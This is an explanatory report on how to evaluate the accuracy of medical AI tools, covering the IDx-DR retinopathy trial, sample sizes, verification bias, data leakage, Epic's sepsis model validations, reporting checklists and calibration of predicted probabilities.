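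The 819 exclude 73 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%, still above the goals. The software reported insufficient image quality after every attempt for the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases lowers sensitivity to 83%. If a clinic instead sends everyone with unreadable images to an eye doctor, sensitivity is 88%, but unadjusted specificity falls from 89.5% to 86% because 23 of them do not have the disease.

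Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but those were the values they had assumed in planning the trial. The hypotheses to be rejected were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, which is well above 75% but below 85%. The specificity result is above both 77.5% and 82.5%. The FDA authorised the system in 2018, partly on these results.

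### What later studies found

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the reference standard. In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same photographs as the software, so disease that didn't show in those photographs was not counted as missed.

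The same difference complicates comparisons with field studies, which mostly use human graders as the reference. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis of prospective studies of various AI systems, reports a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 92.0% across 45,785 patients. That sensitivity is higher than IDx-DR's, but it was measured against a reference that was easier to match.

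The review for the UK National Screening Committee covers two studies of IDx-DR, one American and one German. In both, the system was at least as sensitive as human graders for disease that needs referral, but less specific. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) points out that small losses of specificity matter in a national programme, because false alarms lengthen the hospital queue for everyone.

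*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports on eight commercial systems tested on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy. Three were as sensitive as the human first grader for disease that needs referral, but less specific. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend AI grading. It opened a consultation, until 3 August, on a review that favoured testing the better systems in NHS clinics.

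How a study counts patients with unreadable images can determine whether a system meets its target. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* describes a field study in Dominica in which the system's sensitivity was 77.5% with these patients included and 80.4% without them. The system would therefore meet an 80% target only if they were excluded.

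### Why the confidence bound has to clear the goal

A trial measures sensitivity in a sample of patients, so the result may be higher or lower than the true value by chance. The 95% confidence interval accounts for this. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose a trial passed any system whose estimated sensitivity exceeded a goal of 85%. With 198 sick patients, as many as IDx-DR's trial had, a system with a true sensitivity of 83% would pass more than one time in five, and its maker could improve those odds by running a smaller trial. Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed the goal limits the chance of passing a system that falls short to about 2.5% at most, whatever the size of the trial. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

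The chest X-ray tool in the table had to meet its goals this way. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) was 88.9%, with an interval starting at 85.6%, just above the required 85%. With half as many pneumothorax patients, the same sensitivity would have had an interval starting at about 84%, and the tool would have failed.

A small study can pass only with a very good result. In one of its main analyses, AEYE-DS missed four of 57 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 93%. The confidence interval starts at about 83%, one point above the goal, and a fifth missed patient would have taken it below. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) has since reported three trials of the system with more than 1,200 patients in all.

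### How many patients

The number of sick patients that a study needs depends mainly on the gap between the goal, p0, and the sensitivity that the software really has, p1:

n = [1.96 × √(p0 × (1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1 × (1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 comes from the one-sided 2.5% test. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the software is as good as hoped. For a goal of 85% and a true sensitivity of 90%, the top of the fraction is about 0.907 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is 363. The study passes if the software finds at least 322 of the 363, or 88.7%.

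In the screening programme, one person in 125 has the disease, so finding 363 people with it means screening about 45,000. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the gap narrows.

| Goal | True sensitivity | Sick people needed | Screened at 0.8% prevalence | Tested at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 79 | 9,900 | 400 |
| 80% | 90% | 108 | 13,500 | 540 |
| 85% | 90% | 363 | 45,400 | 1,800 |
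| 85% | 88% | 1,053 | 131,600 | 5,300 |

Screening studies can recruit healthy people more easily than sick ones. With 45,000 healthy people, the study would measure a specificity of 98.5% to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But to show a sensitivity above 85% separately in each age or ethnic group, it would need 363 sick people in every group.

The IDx-DR trial planned for 149 sick patients, with a sensitivity goal of 75% and an expected sensitivity of 85%. The formula gives the same number when the power is raised to 85%. If the goal had been 85% and the true sensitivity had been the 87.2% that the trial measured, the trial would have needed about 2,000 sick patients at 80% power, ten times as many as it had.

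### Adding sick patients

Few makers can screen 45,000 people to test one product, so they deliberately include extra patients who have the disease. The study behind cmTriage used 400 mammograms from women with biopsy-proven cancer and 855 normal ones. At a prevalence of 0.8%, an ordinary screening programme would have to examine 50,000 women to find 400 cancers.

When a study adds extra patients with the disease, the share of its flags that are correct does not show what share will be correct in practice. Aidoc tested its lung-clot software on 498 scans, about half of which showed a clot, and roughly nine in ten flags were correct. The summary in the FDA's file gives a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 22.2%, which is what the same sensitivity and specificity produce when about 2.6% of scans show a clot.

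Sensitivity and specificity can also shift if the added patients are sicker or easier to diagnose than those a clinic would see. The IDx-DR trial adjusted its specificity for the extra recruits but not its sensitivity, although half of its sick patients came from the group with poor blood sugar control. Macdonald and colleagues accept enriched collections for studying rare or difficult cases, but not as a substitute for a large series of consecutive patients.

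### Fixed goals, non-inferiority and superiority

A fixed goal such as 80% is easy to state and doesn't depend on how well any particular doctor performs, but it is lenient where radiologists find 95% of cases and strict where they find 70%. Regulators don't always hold makers to such goals. According to Innolitics' summary of the record for AEYE-DS, the software's specificity was slightly below the goal when it used two images per eye. The maker argued that this posed no risk because sensitivity was high, and the FDA cleared the device.

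A non-inferiority study compares the software with clinicians. Before it starts, the investigators fix a margin, the largest loss of performance they will accept. The software passes if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss larger than the margin. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, used such a margin for interval cancers. A superiority study is harder to pass because the whole interval must lie above zero. Abràmoff and colleagues call their endpoints "superiority", but the IDx-DR trial compared the software with fixed thresholds, not doctors.

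A wide margin can allow a worse system to pass. Suppose the radiologists in the screening programme find 85% of cases, the software finds 80%, and the margin is ten percentage points. A large study might estimate the difference at between −8 and −2 points. The software passes, even though the whole interval is below zero, which shows that it is worse than the radiologists. Per 100,000 people, it misses 160 cases and the radiologists miss 120. If one missed case is as bad as 49 false alarms, the software would have to raise 1,960 fewer false alarms than the radiologists to make up for the 40 extra missed cases.

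A weak comparator has a similar effect in either kind of study. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading standard as the IDx-DR trial used. Software that found only half of all cases could pass a test of superiority to the doctors in the first two studies. Macdonald and colleagues want the comparator to be graders with the usual qualifications, working under normal conditions, because people who grade a test set in a laboratory may perform differently.

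The reference standard can favour the clinicians instead. In the London study it was biased towards the first human grader, whose grades helped determine the final grade. Random errors in a reference standard shrink the measured difference between software and clinicians, which makes non-inferiority easier to show and superiority harder.

The definition of disease also matters. Scotland has used iGradingM for first grading since 2011, yet the review for the UK National Screening Committee rates it as less sensitive than human graders for any retinopathy. But Macdonald and colleagues note that missing the mildest grade is unlikely to harm anyone, whereas missing sight-threatening disease is likely to. A single sensitivity for any retinopathy gives both errors equal weight.

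The comparator can also be an earlier version of the same product. In 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR as equivalent to version 2.0, using data from the 2017 trial, according to Innolitics. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, almost the same as before. If a rule let each version be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could all pass and together lower sensitivity by ten points. Also requiring a fixed minimum sensitivity would prevent that.

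## Collecting test data that gives a true accuracy figure

A study can enrol enough patients and meet its goal, yet still report an accuracy that the software never reaches in a clinic. This can happen if the sick patients in the study are unusually easy to diagnose, if the records give some people the wrong diagnosis, or if the developers trained the software on the same people. Enrolling more patients reduces the effect of chance but does not correct these problems, so a larger study only narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

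### Patients as they will arrive

The cheapest way to build a test set is to take patients with a firm diagnosis from a hospital's files and add healthy volunteers. This leaves out the people who are hard to classify.

The effect can be large. In the invented screening programme, suppose half of the 800 sick people have advanced disease and half have early disease. Suppose the software finds 95% of the advanced cases and 65% of the early ones, which is 80% overall. Suppose also that one healthy person in ten has a harmless abnormality, and that the software flags 10.5% of these people but only 0.5% of the other healthy people, which gives the programme's specificity of 98.5%. A test set made up of advanced cases and healthy volunteers with no abnormality would show a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.5%. A planner using those figures would expect about 60% of flags to be correct,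 but in use about 30% would be.

Hospital data show the same effect. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. In 68% of the visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits and 0.75 among patients the emergency department admitted. Both figures are correct, but a doctor caring for admitted patients needs the second.

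The usual safeguard against an unrepresentative sample is to enrol every eligible patient who arrives during a fixed period. A reader can check for this problem by comparing the ages, disease stages and prevalence in the study with those in the clinic.

### The reference standard

Before researchers see the software's results, they have to decide how they will determine which patients are sick. The people who make each diagnosis should not know what the software reported.

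Makers of large image collections often save effort by labelling the images with a program that searches radiologists' written reports for disease names. Radiologists write these reports to answer the referring doctor's question, so they may not mention an old or unrelated finding, and they can't mention disease they overlooked. When a disease is rare, even a few wrong labels greatly distort the results. If the program wrongly labelled 1% of the healthy people in the screening programme as sick, it would add 992 false cases to the 800 real ones. The software would correctly classify nearly all of these people as healthy, but they would be counted as missed cases, and its measured sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 37%.

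Test labels taken from radiology reports can also make software look more accurate than it is. Software trained on such reports tends to repeat the radiologists' omissions, and a test that treats the same kind of report as the truth counts those omissions as correct.

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers define it by rules. Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions using the same patients and scores.

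| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The highest and lowest AUROCs differ by as much as those of many rival products, so comparing two sepsis models means little unless both studies defined sepsis the same way.

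The definition also sets when sepsis begins, and that time may be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert that came four hours before the patient met the definition could therefore still be three hours later than the clinicians' decision.

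### When only flagged patients get the biopsy

Doctors rarely biopsy people whose screening result is normal. A study that counts only people who had a biopsy therefore leaves out most of the missed cases, an error that statisticians call verification bias.

In the screening programme, the software flags 2,128 people, and all of them have a biopsy. If nobody else has one, the study finds no missed cases and sensitivity appears to be 100%. The programme could also biopsy a random tenth of the 97,872 people the software cleared to look for missed cases.

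| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all biopsied | 640 | 1,488 |
| Not flagged, one in ten biopsied | 16 | 9,771 |

Uncorrected, the table gives a sensitivity of 640 out of 656, or 97.6%, which is much too high, and a specificity of 9,771 out of 11,259, or 86.8%, which is much too low. Multiplying the second row by ten corrects both, because each person in it represents ten whom the software cleared. That gives 160 missed cases and 97,710 people correctly cleared, which yields the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98.5%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

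The corrected sensitivity depends on only 16 people. By chance the number could easily have been 10 or 25, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 72% to 86%. The correction also assumes that the programme chose the tenth at random. If doctors instead chose people with worrying symptoms, the sample might contain 64 of the 160 missed cases. Multiplying by ten would then give 640 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%.

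Few programmes would biopsy thousands of people with normal results. Breast screening studies instead follow everyone and count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. This method is imperfect because some interval cancers began to grow only after the screen.

Sepsis studies have a related problem. Wong and colleagues note that their Sepsis-3 rules count a patient as a case only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis or treated for it is not counted as a missed case. An alert may also prompt the doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later confirm it. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals where the alerts were live, but the sepsis rate there did not change after the hospitals switched to the new model. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the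 second problem by running the model without showing clinicians the scores.

### Separate patients and a fixed threshold

Leakage means that information from the test patients, or about their diagnoses, reaches the model in a way that would not happen in clinical use. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for prediction models, defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data. A developer who divides a collection by image instead of by patient breaks this rule, because one person's left eye may go into the training set and the right eye into the test set. The model can then score well partly by recognising the person. Leakage usually shows up as a sharp fall in accuracy on the first patients who are new to the model.

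Using the same test set repeatedly also inflates the accuracy figure, even when no patient appears twice. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on 100 sick patients, and each version has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will show about 87% by luck alone. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results inflates the figure too, because the developer picks the setting that happened to suit those patients.

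Wong and colleagues chose their thresholds from the test data. That made the four health systems comparable, but a hospital can't choose a threshold from data on patients who haven't arrived yet. Tuttle and colleagues fixed the threshold at 25, Epic's recommended starting value, and the model caught 62% of cases. In Michigan, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14, so a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer.

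### Inputs the software cannot use

The IDx-DR trial showed how much a result can depend on patients whose photographs the software can't read. Missing data also affects alerts that use medical records. Epic's revised sepsis model gives unstable scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan.

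Counting the excluded patients as missed cases would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% in Michigan. Whether to count them depends on the intended use. A hospital that wants early warnings on its wards can leave them out, but one that wants help recognising sepsis when patients arrive has to include them.

### Software that recognises the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others.

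Researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia, using images from both the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana. They also found that a network could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly. Knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, because ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86.

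In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that occurs alongside the disease in the training data but is not part of it. Treatment can be a shortcut. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube inserted to drain the air, and a model that learns to detect the tube will do well on patients who have already been diagnosed but badly on undiagnosed patients, who don't yet have one.

Randomly splitting one collection into training and test images can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well in both parts. Testing the finished model on patients from places or times not used to build it, called external validation, often reveals the problem. Researchers can also test whether a model still works within a single hospital, or on untreated patients only.

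### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model combined several of these errors. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and released it in 2018. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

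Epic had identified its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

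In June 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and others published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

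At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a PPV of 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 843 it found, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

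Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's remaining accuracy came from the doctors. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time cutting off the scores at an earlier point.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
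| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the definition. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score rose partly because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Without that information it ranked patients no better than chance.

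Another possible explanation is that early scores are worse because the record contains less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than that of Epic's model. Missing data probably explains part of the fall, but not all of it. Epic's spokesperson replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). An alert could help patients even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, for instance by speeding up treatment, but only a trial can show that.

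### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, a different kind of model built from many small decision trees and trained on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Its inputs still include the drugs that patients receive.

In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi tested it on 35,076 emergency visits and found an AUROC of 0.90, according to Tuttle and colleagues. Three larger or broader evaluations followed in 2026.

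| Hospitals | Retrained locally | Alerts visible to staff | AUROC per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US health systems (Wong) | Yes | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham (Dutta) | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| Tufts Medicine (Tuttle) | No | No | 0.86 |

Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same visits. It had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The revised model had a PPV of 13% to 26% and did better at every hospital and every threshold.

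The revised model also depends less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model's alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, the AUROC did not fall under the Sepsis-3 definition and fell slightly under SEP-1. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors often order that test first, so 0.75 may better reflect what the model adds.

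False alarms remain the main weakness, and muting repeat alerts can make performance worse. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 because early false alerts had silenced later correct ones.

### How far accuracy falls at a new site

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviews the results of 86 algorithms that read medical images. Accuracy was lower on outside data for 81% of them. The AUROC or a similar measure fell by at least 0.05 for about half of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for about a quarter.

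Results for hospital alerts vary more. TechTarget describes a Northwell Health review that combined 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported for its first version. Part of that gap comes from the change in definition, not the change of hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first version caught only 14.7% of cases within six hours in two county emergency departments, with a PPV of 7.6%.

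Some models transfer well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke Health, on 205,005 emergency visits at another health system, Summa Health, and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960.

The type of hospital explains part of the variation. The first Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with the revised model, which did worse at the two specialist referral centres than at the health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. They think it detects sepsis present on arrival more easily than sepsis that begins on the ward. A hospital therefore learns more from a test at a similar hospital than from an average over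 many sites, and most from a silent test on its own patients.

### Reporting and appraisal checklists

Readers can spot these problems only if researchers describe what they did. TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, applies to studies that build or test a prediction model. Its 27 items require researchers to report, among other things:

- where the data came from, when, and how well the patients represent the intended population
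- how they defined the disease, and whether the people who judged it were blind to other information
- how they chose the sample size and handled missing data
- how the test patients differ from the training patients
- accuracy with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, in September 2025 (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It adds items on where the data came from, how people labelled it, and testing on outside data, according to the guide *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

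Both are reporting standards, so a badly designed study can still meet them in full. Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. Reviewers can judge quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The questions cover the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers check for leakage and ask whether each input would be available at the moment of use. In the part on testing, an answer of "no" or "probably no" signals a high risk of bias in that area.

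Compliance with TRIPOD+AI is poor so far. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality of Artificial Intelligence Prediction* compared 214 abstracts of orthopaedic studies from before the guideline with 308 from the 18 months after it. None of the 522 met all four criteria checked. The share reporting the numbers of both patients and outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Full papers do better than abstracts but still fall short. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found average adherence of 60% in 28 studies of AI in sexual health after cancer. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reviewed models that predict the course of COVID-19 and found that no study justified its sample size.

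*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* suggests that the items added for AI have made STARD-AI long enough to discourage its use. Researchers also tend to report the measure that is easiest to calculate. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, of 75 studies of AI for patients with sepsis in intensive care, 64 reported an AUROC, but only 38 reported whether the predicted risks matched patients' outcomes, and only three tested the model prospectively.

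## Checking that a stated probability is true, overall and for each group of patients

Many diagnostic models give a probability as well as a flag. A doctor who sees "10% risk of cancer" will take it to mean that about ten of every hundred such patients have cancer. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates in this way. The threshold rule depends on calibration, because a doctor who follows it will be using the wrong risk if the true risk is double what the screen shows.

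### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Suppose a model gave each of the 800 sick people in the screening programme a 60% probability of disease, and each of the 99,200 healthy people 40%. Its AUROC would be 1, a perfect ranking. But a programme that recalls anyone with a risk of 2% or more would recall all 100,000, and the healthy people would be told they had a 40% chance of disease.

A model that gave every patient a probability of 0.8% would have the right average but be useless, because it wouldn't separate patients who have the disease from those who don't. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, compare this to a weather forecaster who forecasts the long-run average every day.

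Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two British scores, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a validation study of 2 million patients, their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206. Framingham ranked patients slightly better but would have led to far more unnecessary treatment.

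### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and his co-authors distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The loosest, mean calibration, requires the average predicted probability to match the share of patients who have the disease. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, did not meet this standard among the 894 women in its validation study. Its probabilities added up to about 353 expected cancers, but 434 women had cancer, giving a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.23, where 1 is ideal.

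The calibration intercept expresses the same error on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Its ideal value is 0, but for ADNEX it was 0.81, so the true odds of cancer were on average a little over twice the stated odds. A woman whose risk ADNEX put at 10%, the usual threshold for more extensive surgery, had a risk of roughly 20%. The sign can be misread, because Van Calster and his co-authors treat a positive intercept as underestimation, whereas *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* treats it as overestimation.

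Weak calibration also requires a calibration slope of 1, which means that the probabilities are neither too extreme nor too moderate. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93. A model for blocked coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, had a slope of only 0.63 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. At that slope, leaving aside any overall shift, a stated probability of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of about 80%, and a stated 10% to about 20%. The usual cause of a slope below 1 is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and gives probabilities that are too extreme.

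Most people use "calibration" to mean moderate calibration, which requires that among patients given any particular probability, the share who have the disease equals that probability. A model with a perfect calibration intercept and slope can still fail this test, because the relation between stated and true risk may be curved. Strong calibration would require correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and his co-authors call utopian.

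### How to read a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients who were sick on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The model understates risk where its curve is above the diagonal and overstates risk where it is below.

The table gives the points of such a plot for 1,000 invented patients at the specialist clinic, where 20% have the disease.

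| Stated probability | Patients | Expected cases | Actual cases | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 45% | 100 | 45 | 35 | 35% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 | 55% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20% |

The predicted and observed totals agree exactly, so mean calibration is perfect. The plot would still start above the diagonal and end below it, the usual pattern when a model's predictions are too extreme. A doctor who investigates only patients with a stated risk of 8% or more would send home the 500 patients in the top row, although their true risk is 10%.

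Grouping patients like this is crude because the result changes with the choice of groups. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a smoothed curve with confidence intervals. Their 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise curve. In the screening programme, a sample with 200 cases would need 25,000 people. Most of them would have predicted probabilities near zero, so the curve would still be least certain around the threshold.

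### What a single summary can hide

Machine-learning researchers often summarize the plot with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort patients into bins by stated probability, take the gap between the average probability and the observed share in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of patients. The ECE for the clinic table is 5 percentage points.

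For a rare disease, the ECE's weighting by group size can hide large errors in the probabilities given to flagged patients. The screening software flags 2,128 people, of whom 30% are sick. If it gave each of them a probability of 60% and gave the other 97,872 people the correct 0.16%, the ECE would be only 0.6 percentage points, because the flagged people are about 2% of the total. That looks excellent, but the flagged patients are the ones with whom doctors discuss the software's number, and that number would be twice their true risk.

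Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If a model gives a probability of 2% to 1,000 people whose true risk is 8%, and 8% to 1,000 people whose true risk is 2%, a bin from 0 to 10% has an average probability of 5% and an observed share of 5%. The measured error is zero, but a programme with a 5% threshold would recall the 1,000 people whose true risk is 2% and not the 1,000 whose true risk is 8%.

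The number and placement of bins change the result too. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across patient groups, calculated ECE for 1,248 combinations in two ways. The average was 0.069 with bins of equal width and 0.076 with bins containing equal numbers of patients. The two methods ranked the combinations almost identically, so the choice between them was a minor problem. Averaging was a bigger problem because ECE understated the worst errors and, for some patient characteristics, misidentified where they occurred.

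The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test uses a p-value to judge whether a model is calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated. A badly calibrated model can pass the test in a small study, and a model with only a trivial error can fail it in a very large one. The p-value also does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

### When the disease is rarer than in the training data

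Calibration often breaks when software moves to a population with a different prevalence. Suppose developers train a model on hospital patients of whom 30% are sick, and it gives one patient a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. The odds for an average patient in that hospital are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, so this patient's findings have multiplied the odds by 1/0.43, or 2.33. In the screening programme, where 0.8% are sick, the starting odds are 0.008/0.992, or 0.0081. Multiplied by 2.33 they come to 0.0188, which is a probability of about 1.8%. With p for the training prevalence and q for the new one, the correction is

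corrected odds = stated odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Without the correction, a programme with a 2% threshold would recall everyone to whom the model gives a 2% risk, although their corrected risk is about one in 2,600. The programme would recall only people to whom the model gives a risk of 52% or more if it applied the correction.

Developers need the same correction when they deliberately build a model on a balanced sample. *Development and internal validation of VA-BLED for 1-year esophageal variceal bleeding risk* describes a model that predicts bleeding in liver disease. It was built on a sample in which half the patients had bled, then adjusted for populations in which 5%, 10% or 15% bleed.

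The correction is valid if the disease presents in the same way in both populations and only its frequency differs, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains. This condition often fails when a classifier moves from hospital to screening, because screening finds smaller and earlier disease.

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, which estimates the probability of 11 heart conditions from an electrocardiogram, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. About 5% of them had aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the model's average stated probability was 40%. Only 0.6% had fluid around the heart, but the average stated probability was 39%. The model still ranked patients fairly well on both conditions, with AUROCs of 0.78 and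 0.77.

The probabilities were just as inflated in the developers' own test data, so the move to Boston had not caused the error. The model's final layer treated every condition as about equally likely to be present or absent, however common it really was. Correcting the odds for how common each condition was in the training data cut the average error in the developers' data from 25 percentage points to 1.4, and required no outcome data from the new hospital. In Boston the correction worked for most conditions, but for weakness of the right side of the heart the average probability was still about 11%, when 5.8% of patients had the condition.

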